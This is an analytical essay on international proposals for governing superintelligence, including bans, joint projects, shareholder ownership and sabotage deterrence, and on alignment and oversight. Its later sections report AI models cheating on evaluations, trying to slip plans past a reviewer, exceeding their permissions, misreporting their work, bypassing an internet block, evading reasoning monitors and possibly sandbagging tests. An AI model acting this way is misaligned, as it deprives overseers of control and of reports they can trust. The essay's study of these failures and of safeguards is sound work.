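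Scher and colleagues present this route as a hypothetical scenario and don't recommend it. It is also hard to reconcile with their case for stopping early, because nothing would cap training during the first stages. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a very similar text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is more consistent on this point. It advises against smaller steps that merely keep the option of a shutdown open, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

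### Broader and looser versions

The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would stay in place until the public also supported developing it.

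When the statement appeared in October 2025, its supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

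The signatures are evidence of wide concern, but only weak evidence of support for a treaty like MIRI's. The statement has no compute limit and no rules on research or enforcement. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* quotes a supporter who calls the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

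*New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a survey of the debate that followed the statement, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any policy for carrying it out would be much less pleasant to sign. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

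Ball also did not see how existing AI research could continue under a ban that lasts until somebody proves superintelligence safe. The survey's author replies that the statement covers only systems that might plausibly be superintelligent. On that reading, little would change for several years if superintelligence is as far off as the statement's loudest critics believe. But Ball's concern would still apply later, because scientists may need to study very capable systems before they can agree on how to control them. The MIRI agreement addresses this only in part, by allowing exceptions for safety evaluations.

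Andrea Miotti, who also co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, drafted a treaty two years before MIRI did, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). His treaty provides the kind of moratorium that MAGIC would need. Its cap is also 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP, and it bans AGI regardless of how much compute the developer used.

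Miotti's proposal is stricter than the MIRI agreement in one respect, because it prohibits possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP by MIRI's account, so people would have had to stop using it. But the proposal does not ban research. Governments would review the cap every year and lower it as algorithms improved. They would also negotiate to create an international agency to study how to control powerful AI, and the agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build AGI and superintelligence safely.

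In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher cap and relies more on national law. He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. The chapter "How to not build AGI" sets limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The second limit is roughly the combined full speed of 100,000 H100s.

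Aguirre expects these caps to prevent superintelligence, but they are probably too high to prevent AGI. To discourage AGI, he would make developers liable for any harm from a system with all three properties, even if they had taken reasonable care. Some people could also face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but is narrow because it can only drive. Legislators could change liability law fairly quickly, but Aguirre accepts that preventing large-scale disasters ultimately takes regulation. He would add a licensing system that required safety guarantees for the most capable systems before anyone developed them.

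His training cap equals the one Forethought would impose on countries outside its joint project. He also expects enforcement to be easier, because he thinks existing AI chips have enough built-in security for a first version and governments would therefore need the cooperation of only a handful of hardware companies. But Scher and colleagues think owners could refuse the necessary updates and that reliable remote controls are probably two to five years away, so inspectors would have to visit the chips.

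### The benefits a ban would forgo

A ban could deprive people of great benefits if advanced AI would do as much good as its developers hope. Aguirre reports that people who pursue superintelligence talk of curing all diseases, reversing ageing and making breakthroughs in energy. If even part of this is realistic, superintelligence could save some of the people who would die during a long halt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence would save 10 million lives a year, but that building it now would carry a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 800 million lives, so a halt that removed the danger would be worthwhile even if it lasted nearly 80 years. With a 1% risk, the break-even point falls to 8 years, or to 4 if the halt only halves that risk. A halt of several decades is therefore easy to justify at the level of risk that Scher and colleagues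 discuss, but hard at a much lower one. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and gains in wealth, which would weaken it.

Supporters of a ban reply that people could have many of the benefits without superintelligence. In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that a ban would not mean giving up AI's promise. He wants companies to build "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks such tools could transform medicine and speed up science, and elsewhere in the work he predicts that the limits would still leave room for an enormous AI and chip industry. Under the MIRI agreement, people could keep using existing general models, and companies could develop new specialised ones for purposes such as drug discovery and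 climate modelling.

This reply works better for Aguirre's proposal than for MIRI's, which would hold general models at roughly their level when it took effect. Specialised tools may not achieve everything people hope for. For instance, a model that predicts how a drug binds to a protein cannot plan and run a whole research programme. If such tools could save half of the 10 million lives in the example, 5 million lives a year would still be lost under the halt, and the break-even points would double. Nobody knows the real share.

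How much people would give up under the MIRI agreement also depends on when governments sign it. If they signed later, people would keep more capable models and so give up less, but inspectors would have to monitor the use of those models much more closely.

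## Plans that combine a ban with a joint project, and plans that reject both

Most people who propose a ban on superintelligence also describe how it could end, and this part of their plans begins to resemble a joint project. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the MIRI agreement's restrictions: a globally monitored development project, a long record of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that alignment methods work on superintelligence, and strong government controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. The exact list is open to debate, and governments might add conditions of their own.

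### A ban first, then a laboratory

*A Narrow Path* (2024) puts the ban and the joint work in sequence. It comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and directs, and has three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** Countries build international institutions so that the ban survives geopolitical rivalry and rogue developers.
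- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, as a basis for "transformative AI under human control".

Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* includes GUARD, a joint international project for alignment research. One commenter took the plan's core idea to be a Manhattan Project for intelligence with "a ban on competitors", which is nearly the definition of an exclusive joint project.

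Besides limiting the size of training runs, Phase 0 would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can escape the environment they run in, and systems whose behaviour nobody can bound in advance. Developers would need a licence for models above a certain size. The rule against AIs improving AIs covers only systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, not software that people write by hand. Another reader objected that the rule still covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, because training is a form of optimisation.

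In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti discusses the plan's estimate that superintelligence could arrive in 3 to 15 years. He chose a 20-year ban partly so that the drafters would have to check whether their measures would hold for that long. Another reason was that governments are slow, and he thinks people who know how long it takes to build institutions tend to find 20 years too short, if anything. A fixed period is easier to write into a treaty than a list of conditions, but it could run out before anyone had solved alignment. Miotti agrees with his interviewer that the ban should in principle last as long as the problem does.

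He compares the study of intelligence today with the study of heat before anyone could measure temperature. Developers know that more compute will give them a more capable model, but they can't say in advance when a model will program as well as a person or become good at persuasion. If researchers learned to predict this, their success would be a fairly good test for ending a ban, since outsiders could check the predictions against finished models. But nobody could train the most capable models during the ban, so researchers would have to trust a theory they had tested only on weaker ones.

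Enforcement in Phase 0 would depend on national regulators who are independent of politicians. This is a weak point in China, where regulators have little protection from political pressure and local officials often benefit when local companies succeed. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, for example, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A ban on superintelligence would probably also need inspectors from outside the country.

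Miotti had co-written the MAGIC proposal in 2023. Both MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* include an international laboratory and a ban on advanced AI development by everyone else, but MAGIC introduces the two together, whereas *A Narrow Path* begins with national bans. MAGIC's consortium could go on to build more capable general systems if it proved them safe, while Miotti says Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* is for developing transformative AI as a tool, not superintelligence.

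Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to impose a ban now instead of waiting for another warning shot. This matches Phase 0 and is compatible with a joint laboratory later. He now emphasizes the ban rather than the laboratory, though he also wanted a ban in 2023.

### Both at once

Governments could also combine the two designs by applying each to different AI systems. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, suggests four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated rules, and developers of higher-risk AI would need licences based on common safety standards. Only an international joint laboratory would be allowed to develop or run very high-risk AI. Nobody, including the laboratory, would be allowed to develop AI that posed an extreme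 risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

This answers the complaint that a joint project would be as reckless as any other builder, because the project would itself be under a ban. But officials would have to assign a system to a level before developers train it, and Miotti's point about prediction applies here too. If they rated a model "very high" and it turned out to be "extreme", the laboratory would already have built it.

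*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines the designs more loosely. National regulators would supervise large training runs, and an international agency modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, would evaluate models and accredit the regulators. Under a separate agreement, countries would get the best AI chips only if they accepted strict oversight. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a public-private project. The plan has no general ban, so it would appeal to people who want shared control of frontier AI but don't think development has to stop. According to the paper, the institutions may take years or decades to build.

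### What remains in dispute

The two camps disagree first about who may train which models in the early years. Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year. The MIRI agreement would forbid this for everyone. MAGIC would forbid it for the company but allow the consortium to do it if the model was no more capable than existing ones. Intelsat for AGI would allow the company to go ahead, because its limit for outsiders is a hundred times higher. The project itself would be training much larger models. On this point MAGIC is closer to the ban than to the other joint project.

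They also disagree about who certifies that it is safe to go further, and on what evidence.

| Proposal | Evidence required | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Possibly a years-long record in alignment, expert consensus on methods and controls on misuse | Probably the Executive Council, at first the US and China |
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | Compelling evidence that the international agency could build AGI and superintelligence safely | The same agency |
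| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement and strong public support | No named body |
| Framework Convention | Sufficient safety measures | Probably a political council with scientific advisers |
| MAGIC | Proof that the consortium's next models are safe | The consortium, or world leaders and AI experts in *Taking control* |
| Intelsat for AGI | None fixed in advance for training | The members, who need two thirds of the votes to deploy a model |

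Under both MAGIC and Miotti's treaty, the institution that judges the evidence would also get to build the system, which gives it a conflict of interest. Under the MIRI agreement, the judges would probably be the two governments with the most to gain from advanced AI. They could lift the ban too early if both wanted the technology badly enough, or either might keep the ban in place after the danger had passed because it distrusted the other.

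The evidence will probably be disputed, so it matters what happens while experts disagree. A ban would stay in force during the dispute, and MAGIC would likewise keep a halt on anything more capable than existing models. Under Intelsat for AGI, training would continue until somebody stopped it. People who think alignment is very hard will want development halted by default, while people who fear that a rival will use the delay to catch up will prefer to let it continue.

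### Companies with shareholders everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to companies and letting people everywhere buy shares in them. His most developed example is a single publicly traded American corporation. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accepted a set of rules for responsible AI, and some of those with the most votes might go to founders. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest up to perhaps 20% per country.

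The US government would regulate the company and could halt development until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. The company could make this promise credible by putting some of its data centres abroad. It could also give a group of countries cryptographic keys that would let two thirds of them, but no single country, switch off the American data centres.

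Supporters of Intelsat for AGI think several states must control the developer to prevent any one state from dominating the others. Bostrom thinks share ownership can do much to prevent this. Property law is old and familiar, whereas a new treaty organisation would be untested when it came under the greatest strain. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose seizing the company. Rival countries could invest in the company instead of competing with it or sabotaging it.

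He also doubts that governments have time for anything more elaborate. As of June 2025, Alphabet and Meta were already publicly traded, so the existing system approximated his model. The plan could start at once, and governments could add international agreements later.

Bostrom gives several reasons for preferring his model to a "CERN for AGI", a research organisation that many governments run together. Governments would have to pay for it and spend a long time setting it up, and AI companies would probably resist it. The organisation would also find it hard to keep secrets, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. CERN itself does not need to keep its physics secret. He concedes that such a project might be fairer than a purely American one and more acceptable to other great powers.

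Intelsat is closer to his model because its members invested money and received a return. The main difference is that private individuals and companies could invest in his version, which would reduce the cost to governments and give more of the elite a stake. AI companies might also prefer to stay independent rather than work as contractors for an international project. But governments might see an official collaboration as more legitimate, and they would dislike paying American tax on their share of the profits.

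Bostrom supports his claim about fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a US government project, even if every American had an equal stake. This comparison gives him little support against Intelsat for AGI, whose nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people. If they shared the project equally among their citizens, the coefficient would be about 0.91, which is within his range for share ownership. The 10% that the plan reserves for all countries in good standing would lower it further.

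A defender of a joint project could also reply that shareholders' votes don't bind the government that hosts the company. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI capabilities rise very quickly, and suggests that officials might then need to work inside the company or that it might become a public-private partnership. As the US government becomes more involved in the company, foreign investors can rely less on its promise to respect them. Bostrom also admits that shareholding is not currently enough to make rivals give up their own AGI efforts, and that China might close its projects for an intergovernmental one but not for an American corporation.

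Supporters of a ban object instead that wider ownership does nothing to make AI safe. It could also make a pause harder, because the influential shareholders Bostrom relies on to resist confiscation would lose money if the government stopped the company for several years. He can answer that the host government keeps the power to stop it, and that he is open to a licensing system that allows only one developer, which would then be under less pressure to race. Adding that licensing system would make his plan an exclusive project under a different owner.

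### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Both main designs assume that governments must agree in advance on who may build advanced AI. Supporters of deterrence think fear can restrain governments without such an agreement. A state that sees a rival approaching AI dominance would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, starting with cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to missile strikes on data centres. Supporters call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect it to emerge by itself, because data centres are easy to damage and no great power would let another gain control over it.

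Governments could make the standoff less dangerous by announcing which steps would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside the data centres. Eventually they might install switches that let either side stop a threatening project. Terrorists are hard to deter this way, so countries would also track AI chips much as they track nuclear material.

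MAIM is a serious problem for any joint project that leaves out a great power. Intelsat for AGI relies on a long lead to make a pause possible, but China might attack the project because of that lead. A defender would answer that the benefits Forethought would offer outsiders give them less reason to attack.

Scher and colleagues accept sabotage too, but only as a last resort for enforcing common limits. A defender of their agreement would say threats work better when everyone has agreed on what is forbidden and inspectors can check compliance. MAIM also does less to address misalignment. If the United States and China advanced at the same pace, neither would dominate the other, but both could still build systems they could not control.

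A later version of the idea adds an international organisation that would hold most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure facilities. Frontier development outside them would be illegal. A large enough minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch the facilities off, and the facilities would be in remote places so that a single state could bomb them as a last resort. The reasoning is that even with equal AI capabilities, each country would have an incentive to automate its industry, army and government faster than the others, and to remove the people who slowed this down.

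With that addition, deterrence becomes an exclusive joint project with unusually strong checks. How it would be set up is more worrying. Mid-sized powers such as France and the UK would press reluctant states to join, partly by declaring in advance when they would consider an attack justified. If a nuclear-armed state took such a declaration for a bluff, or for the first step of a war, the attempt to create the organisation could cause the conflict that the organisation was meant to prevent.

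### A convention for an intelligence explosion

Besides his joint project, MacAskill has proposed an international convention to govern an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems that do AI research might improve one another very quickly. Governments would focus on agreeing on rules for that period, and would not first have to merge or halt their AI projects.

On this view, governments don't have to choose a builder or ban building before they know how fast AI will progress. If progress stayed gradual, they would have avoided the drawbacks of both designs. They might also be more willing to compromise once the danger was obvious.

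Scher and colleagues' argument for stopping early also counts against this approach, because governments might not recognise the start of an intelligence explosion in time.

A supporter of an early joint project would add that negotiations can take longer than an intelligence explosion, and that the leading country would have little reason to share control once it was clearly winning. A convention could address this as MacAskill's provisional treaty for Intelsat for AGI does, by binding governments while nobody knows who will win. Governments would have to agree now on what would trigger the convention and who would have a vote.

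## Misalignment: whether a single careful developer is safe enough

Supporters of a joint project and supporters of a ban agree that competing companies are likely to take too much risk of misalignment. They disagree about how much of the danger would remain without competition. If developers mostly need more time, a project that could pause for several months might make superintelligence safe. If they need knowledge that will take decades to acquire, even a careful project would be little better prepared than the companies.

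Much of the disagreement is about how much alignment research remains and how much AI could speed it up. Suppose the remaining research would take people *R* years at the present pace, and AI systems could do it *m* times as fast. Even if a developer with a one-year lead uses the whole lead for this research, it can finish in time only if *m* is at least *R*. Doubling the pace is enough if two years of work remain, but 30 years of work would require a 30-fold speedup. Nobody knows either number, and this calculation assumes that people could tell when the work was finished.

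### What a lead would change

MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly because it would give the developer time. In Forethought's proposal, he adds that a developer with a monopoly could ban especially dangerous uses of AI, and that a larger lead would reduce the pressure to build dangerous military applications.

A single developer would also find it easier to keep a promise to stop. AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to halt at certain capabilities. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival gets ahead. She argues that a project run by the US government alone could set one list of limits without competition undermining them, though she takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea.

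Government help may also be necessary to protect the model weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies might be unable to stop a determined state from stealing the weights. A thief could then keep training the model without doing any safety work.

With no launch date to meet, the project could spend longer on testing, but this helps only if the tests measure the right thing. Some models can distinguish tests from real use, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such a model might deliberately underperform or hide its goals. A monopoly gives researchers more time to work on this problem, but they would still have to find a solution.

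Having only one developer has a mixed effect on the chance of a fatal mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses control is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5% for a single developer. But developers use similar methods, and if all five would fail for the same reason, the risk is 5% whether there are five of them or one. A sole developer also has no competitor who might notice the flaw first. Hastings-Woodhouse would partly make up for this by giving each approach to alignment its own team, though all the teams would answer to the same leaders.

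MacAskill concedes that bureaucratic incompetence in an international project could lead to an AI takeover. His draft treaty defines a model as safe if developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control, but it sets no level of risk at which the project would have to stop.

### Seven safety measures, and which of them require stopping

Hastings-Woodhouse is more specific and proposes seven measures, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Most of these measures would work equally well in a project run by several governments.

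| Measure | What the project would do | Does it depend on being able to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report dangerous capabilities to the leadership, with protection for dissenters and whistleblowers | Partly, since a warning is of little use if nobody can act on it |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer pauses need senior approval | Yes |
| Board | Experts with legal authority approve or refuse large training runs and new internal uses of a model | Yes, since a refusal halts development |
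| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices, and another estimates the probability of a catastrophe | Partly, for the same reason as reporting |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Analysts track rivals' progress and plan for events such as the theft of model weights | No, but good intelligence can make stopping easier |
| Verification research | Engineers develop ways to check that countries keep an agreement to limit AI | No, but rivals could then agree to stop too |
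| Plan for automated research | The board limits the authority of AI researchers and how much they may speed up development | Yes, since the project must be willing to hold back |

Reports would be due at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and each time effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as computing power, grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared company frameworks, OpenAI's set this factor at 2, Anthropic's at 4 and Google DeepMind's at 6.

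An employee who suspected an imminent danger would ask a designated colleague to halt the run. This colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt within an hour, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker on the line stop production by pulling a cable. In an AGI project, a saboteur could misuse the rule, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage.

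The board would also have to approve each model at several checkpoints: before and after the main phase of training, before staff used the model internally, and before it received access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. American nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designer to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Approval would require a supermajority of the board, so two or three dissenting experts might be enough to block a model.

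Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and she thinks it should be prepared for that. During such a pause it would do much the same as MAGIC and would be hard to distinguish from a ban that allowed safety research, except that it would still have a large staff, many chips and political sponsors waiting for results. She expects organisational incentives to favour people with less cautious views of the risk unless the safeguards are strong.

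Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much automated research can speed up AI development. She calculates that if it made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. But a project with a short lead depends on that acceleration to finish its alignment research in time. It could limit safety research less strictly than capabilities research, though the two often overlap.

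### Whether AI can do the missing research

MacAskill's hopes for a short lead depend on AI systems doing much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGIs would be trustworthy or capable enough to do it. They think people probably couldn't align such systems or get honest work out of misaligned ones, and doubt that anyone could be confident of having done either.

A system that was willing and competent could still mislead people. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that much alignment research has no clear standard of success and that people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. An example might be deciding whether a training method will still work on a model far more capable than any yet tested. If developers train AI systems to produce research that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will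 tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes. If they do, favourable reviews of a safety case by ten copies would be worth little more than a review by one. Bowkis and colleagues fear that developers could end up with a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment and unintentionally release a misaligned system. They conclude that developers first have to train AI systems to do this kind of work reliably, and that the leading ideas for this face unsolved problems.

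The most detailed evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten known failures in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

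Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They combined three to five benchmarks in a geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved results on every one. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They kept one benchmark for each failure secret from the agents.

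Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also outperformed the original model on the secret benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. But the comparison favours Claude, because the agents could revise their methods and the people could not, and because Chen and colleagues took the best of roughly 150 agent attempts. Claude has a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour for an agent compared with $150 for a human researcher.

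A second experiment is closer to what a joint project would need, because a weaker model had to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit that simulates difficult conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, so its score may be somewhat inflated. The two models are also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general capability index, whereas a superintelligence would probably be far ahead of any model that people had reason to trust.

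These results weaken the claim that early systems will not be capable enough to help. Existing systems already do useful alignment research at low cost, as long as people can measure the failure. The results are much weaker evidence about failures that first appear in systems too powerful to correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic published the work on its blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" in the paper's title describes the result better.

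The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

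Some research may also be impossible to speed up. Half-hour experiments let the agents try hundreds of ideas, but Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model has worked on something for days. Suppose ten years of alignment research remain, and a quarter of it can't be sped up because it depends on slow experiments or human judgement. Even infinitely fast AI researchers would then need at least two and a half years, which is longer than the two-year lead a training run ten times larger than a rival's might provide.

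### What OpenAI's tests and pauses showed

OpenAI's experience in autumn 2026 suggests that alignment improvements don't necessarily last from one model to the next. When OpenAI launched *GPT-6 Astra* in September, it described a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

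By the end of the month OpenAI had cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and inaccurately described what it had done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

Part of the cause may have been a trade-off between persistence and safety. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new version was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. A joint project would face the same trade-off, because its members would also want a model that finishes its work.

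GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on OpenAI's test, but Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The tests were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer that relied on OpenAI's test alone would have missed the problem. More time would let a developer run more tests, though it could still omit the one that would reveal a problem.

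OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported several security incidents in summer 2026 in which models being tested gained access to other organisations' systems. These are failures of containment as well as alignment, and a monopoly alone would not prevent them.

OpenAI showed that a company can pause without having a monopoly. It withheld a finished model while competing with Anthropic, and it paused training of its most capable models after one of them bypassed a block on internet access during a training run on 20 September. According to Mint, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the first employee to see the alarm could have had the run halted immediately.

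The pause was short. By mid-November OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access, resumed training and released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In OpenAI's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

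A supporter of a joint project could blame competition for the short pause and expect a developer without rivals to wait longer. A supporter of a ban could answer that OpenAI resumed because it had contained its models better, which doesn't mean it knew how to give them the right goals. Both may be right. A longer pause would have given OpenAI more time to study the problem, but nobody knows how much it would have learned.

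### What researchers could study under a ban

A ban meant to give researchers time to solve alignment could delay the solution if they need advanced systems to study. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of research.

The MIRI agreement would leave room for experiments like those of Chen and colleagues. Each chip they used can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so half an hour of training on one chip takes at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even 1,601 such attempts would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, less than the 10²² FLOP at which a single run would need permission. People could also keep using the model that did the research if it already existed when the ban began. Officials might still object, because agents that improve alignment training could work on capabilities with few changes.

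The objection is stronger for failures that appear only in more capable models. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear at advanced levels of capability, and researchers could not observe these problems in the models a ban permits. They could reply that a system capable enough to show such a failure might also be capable enough to make it irreversible. Researchers would then have to predict the failure from theory and weaker models before anyone built the system, which could take decades and might not work.

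Another worry is that AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the ban ends. The MIRI agreement lets owners keep their chips and provides for monitoring new ones. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every two years during a ten-year ban, it would be 32 times as large at the end. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, each chip would be about 59,000 times (3¹⁰) as effective for training, and the combined increase would be nearly two million times. Developers could then skip many generations of models and have no experience with the ones in between.

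If Scher and colleagues' restrictions on research worked perfectly, only the 32-fold increase in chips would remain, and governments could phase it in because the chips would be in monitored facilities. They could, for instance, raise the training limit by a factor of 3, study the new models for a year and decide whether to raise it again. A jump is more likely if the agreement collapses, because nobody would control the pace.

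Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would reduce this danger. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They chose the more permissive design so that people could keep using existing AI. A joint project would have a similar problem if it paused. Chips and ideas could also accumulate during the pause, and the project's sponsors would probably be eager to use them.

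### What would settle the question

If a correction keeps working as models become more capable, alignment is probably easier than Scher and colleagues think. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests tracking this for deception, jailbreaks and the exploitation of loopholes, and treating persistent difficulty with them as a sign that alignment is hard. Outsiders should write some of the tests after training has finished, so the developer cannot have trained the model to pass them. Good results over several generations would suggest that *R* is small. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against a small *R*, but it is only one model from one company.

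Better predictions of failures would also help. Chen and colleagues propose training a system on earlier generations of models to forecast which new failures will appear in the next generation. If its forecasts proved reliable, a developer would have some reason to trust a judgement about a model before building it. If developers kept discovering serious failures only after training, the case for a ban would be stronger.

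Researchers could test how well AI helps with harder research by hiding errors in safety arguments and comparing the number found by AI agents with the number found by human experts. This would directly address Bowkis and colleagues' concern, but only for the kinds of error people can think of. If the agents all missed the same errors, adding more agents would not make the assessment much more reliable.

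It also matters why developers resume after a pause. If a developer paused for a year despite serious losses, and resumed only after independent experts accepted its safety case, that would be evidence that a careful developer is possible. If pauses usually ended when a competitor released a new model, supporters of a joint project could still hope that a monopoly would remove the competitive pressure. They would find it harder to explain a government project that went ahead without a safety case even though it had no close rival.

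## Racing: whether rivals stay out and how a breach would be detected

A joint project can develop AGI carefully only while rivals stay out, and a ban works only while everyone obeys it. Both designs therefore require a way to find out what other countries are doing with their chips in time to respond.

### What each design has to check

Members of an exclusive joint project have to know that nobody outside it is training above the limit. They can supervise their own work because they run the data centres. Inspectors under the MIRI agreement would watch outsiders in much the same way, but they would also have to check the United States and China, and make sure that researchers everywhere were not looking for better training methods.

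The extra inspections may make a ban easier to accept in one respect. Under Intelsat for AGI, foreign inspectors would examine Chinese data centres while American companies continued to build more capable models. Under a ban, Chinese inspectors would also examine American data centres, and neither country would pull ahead.

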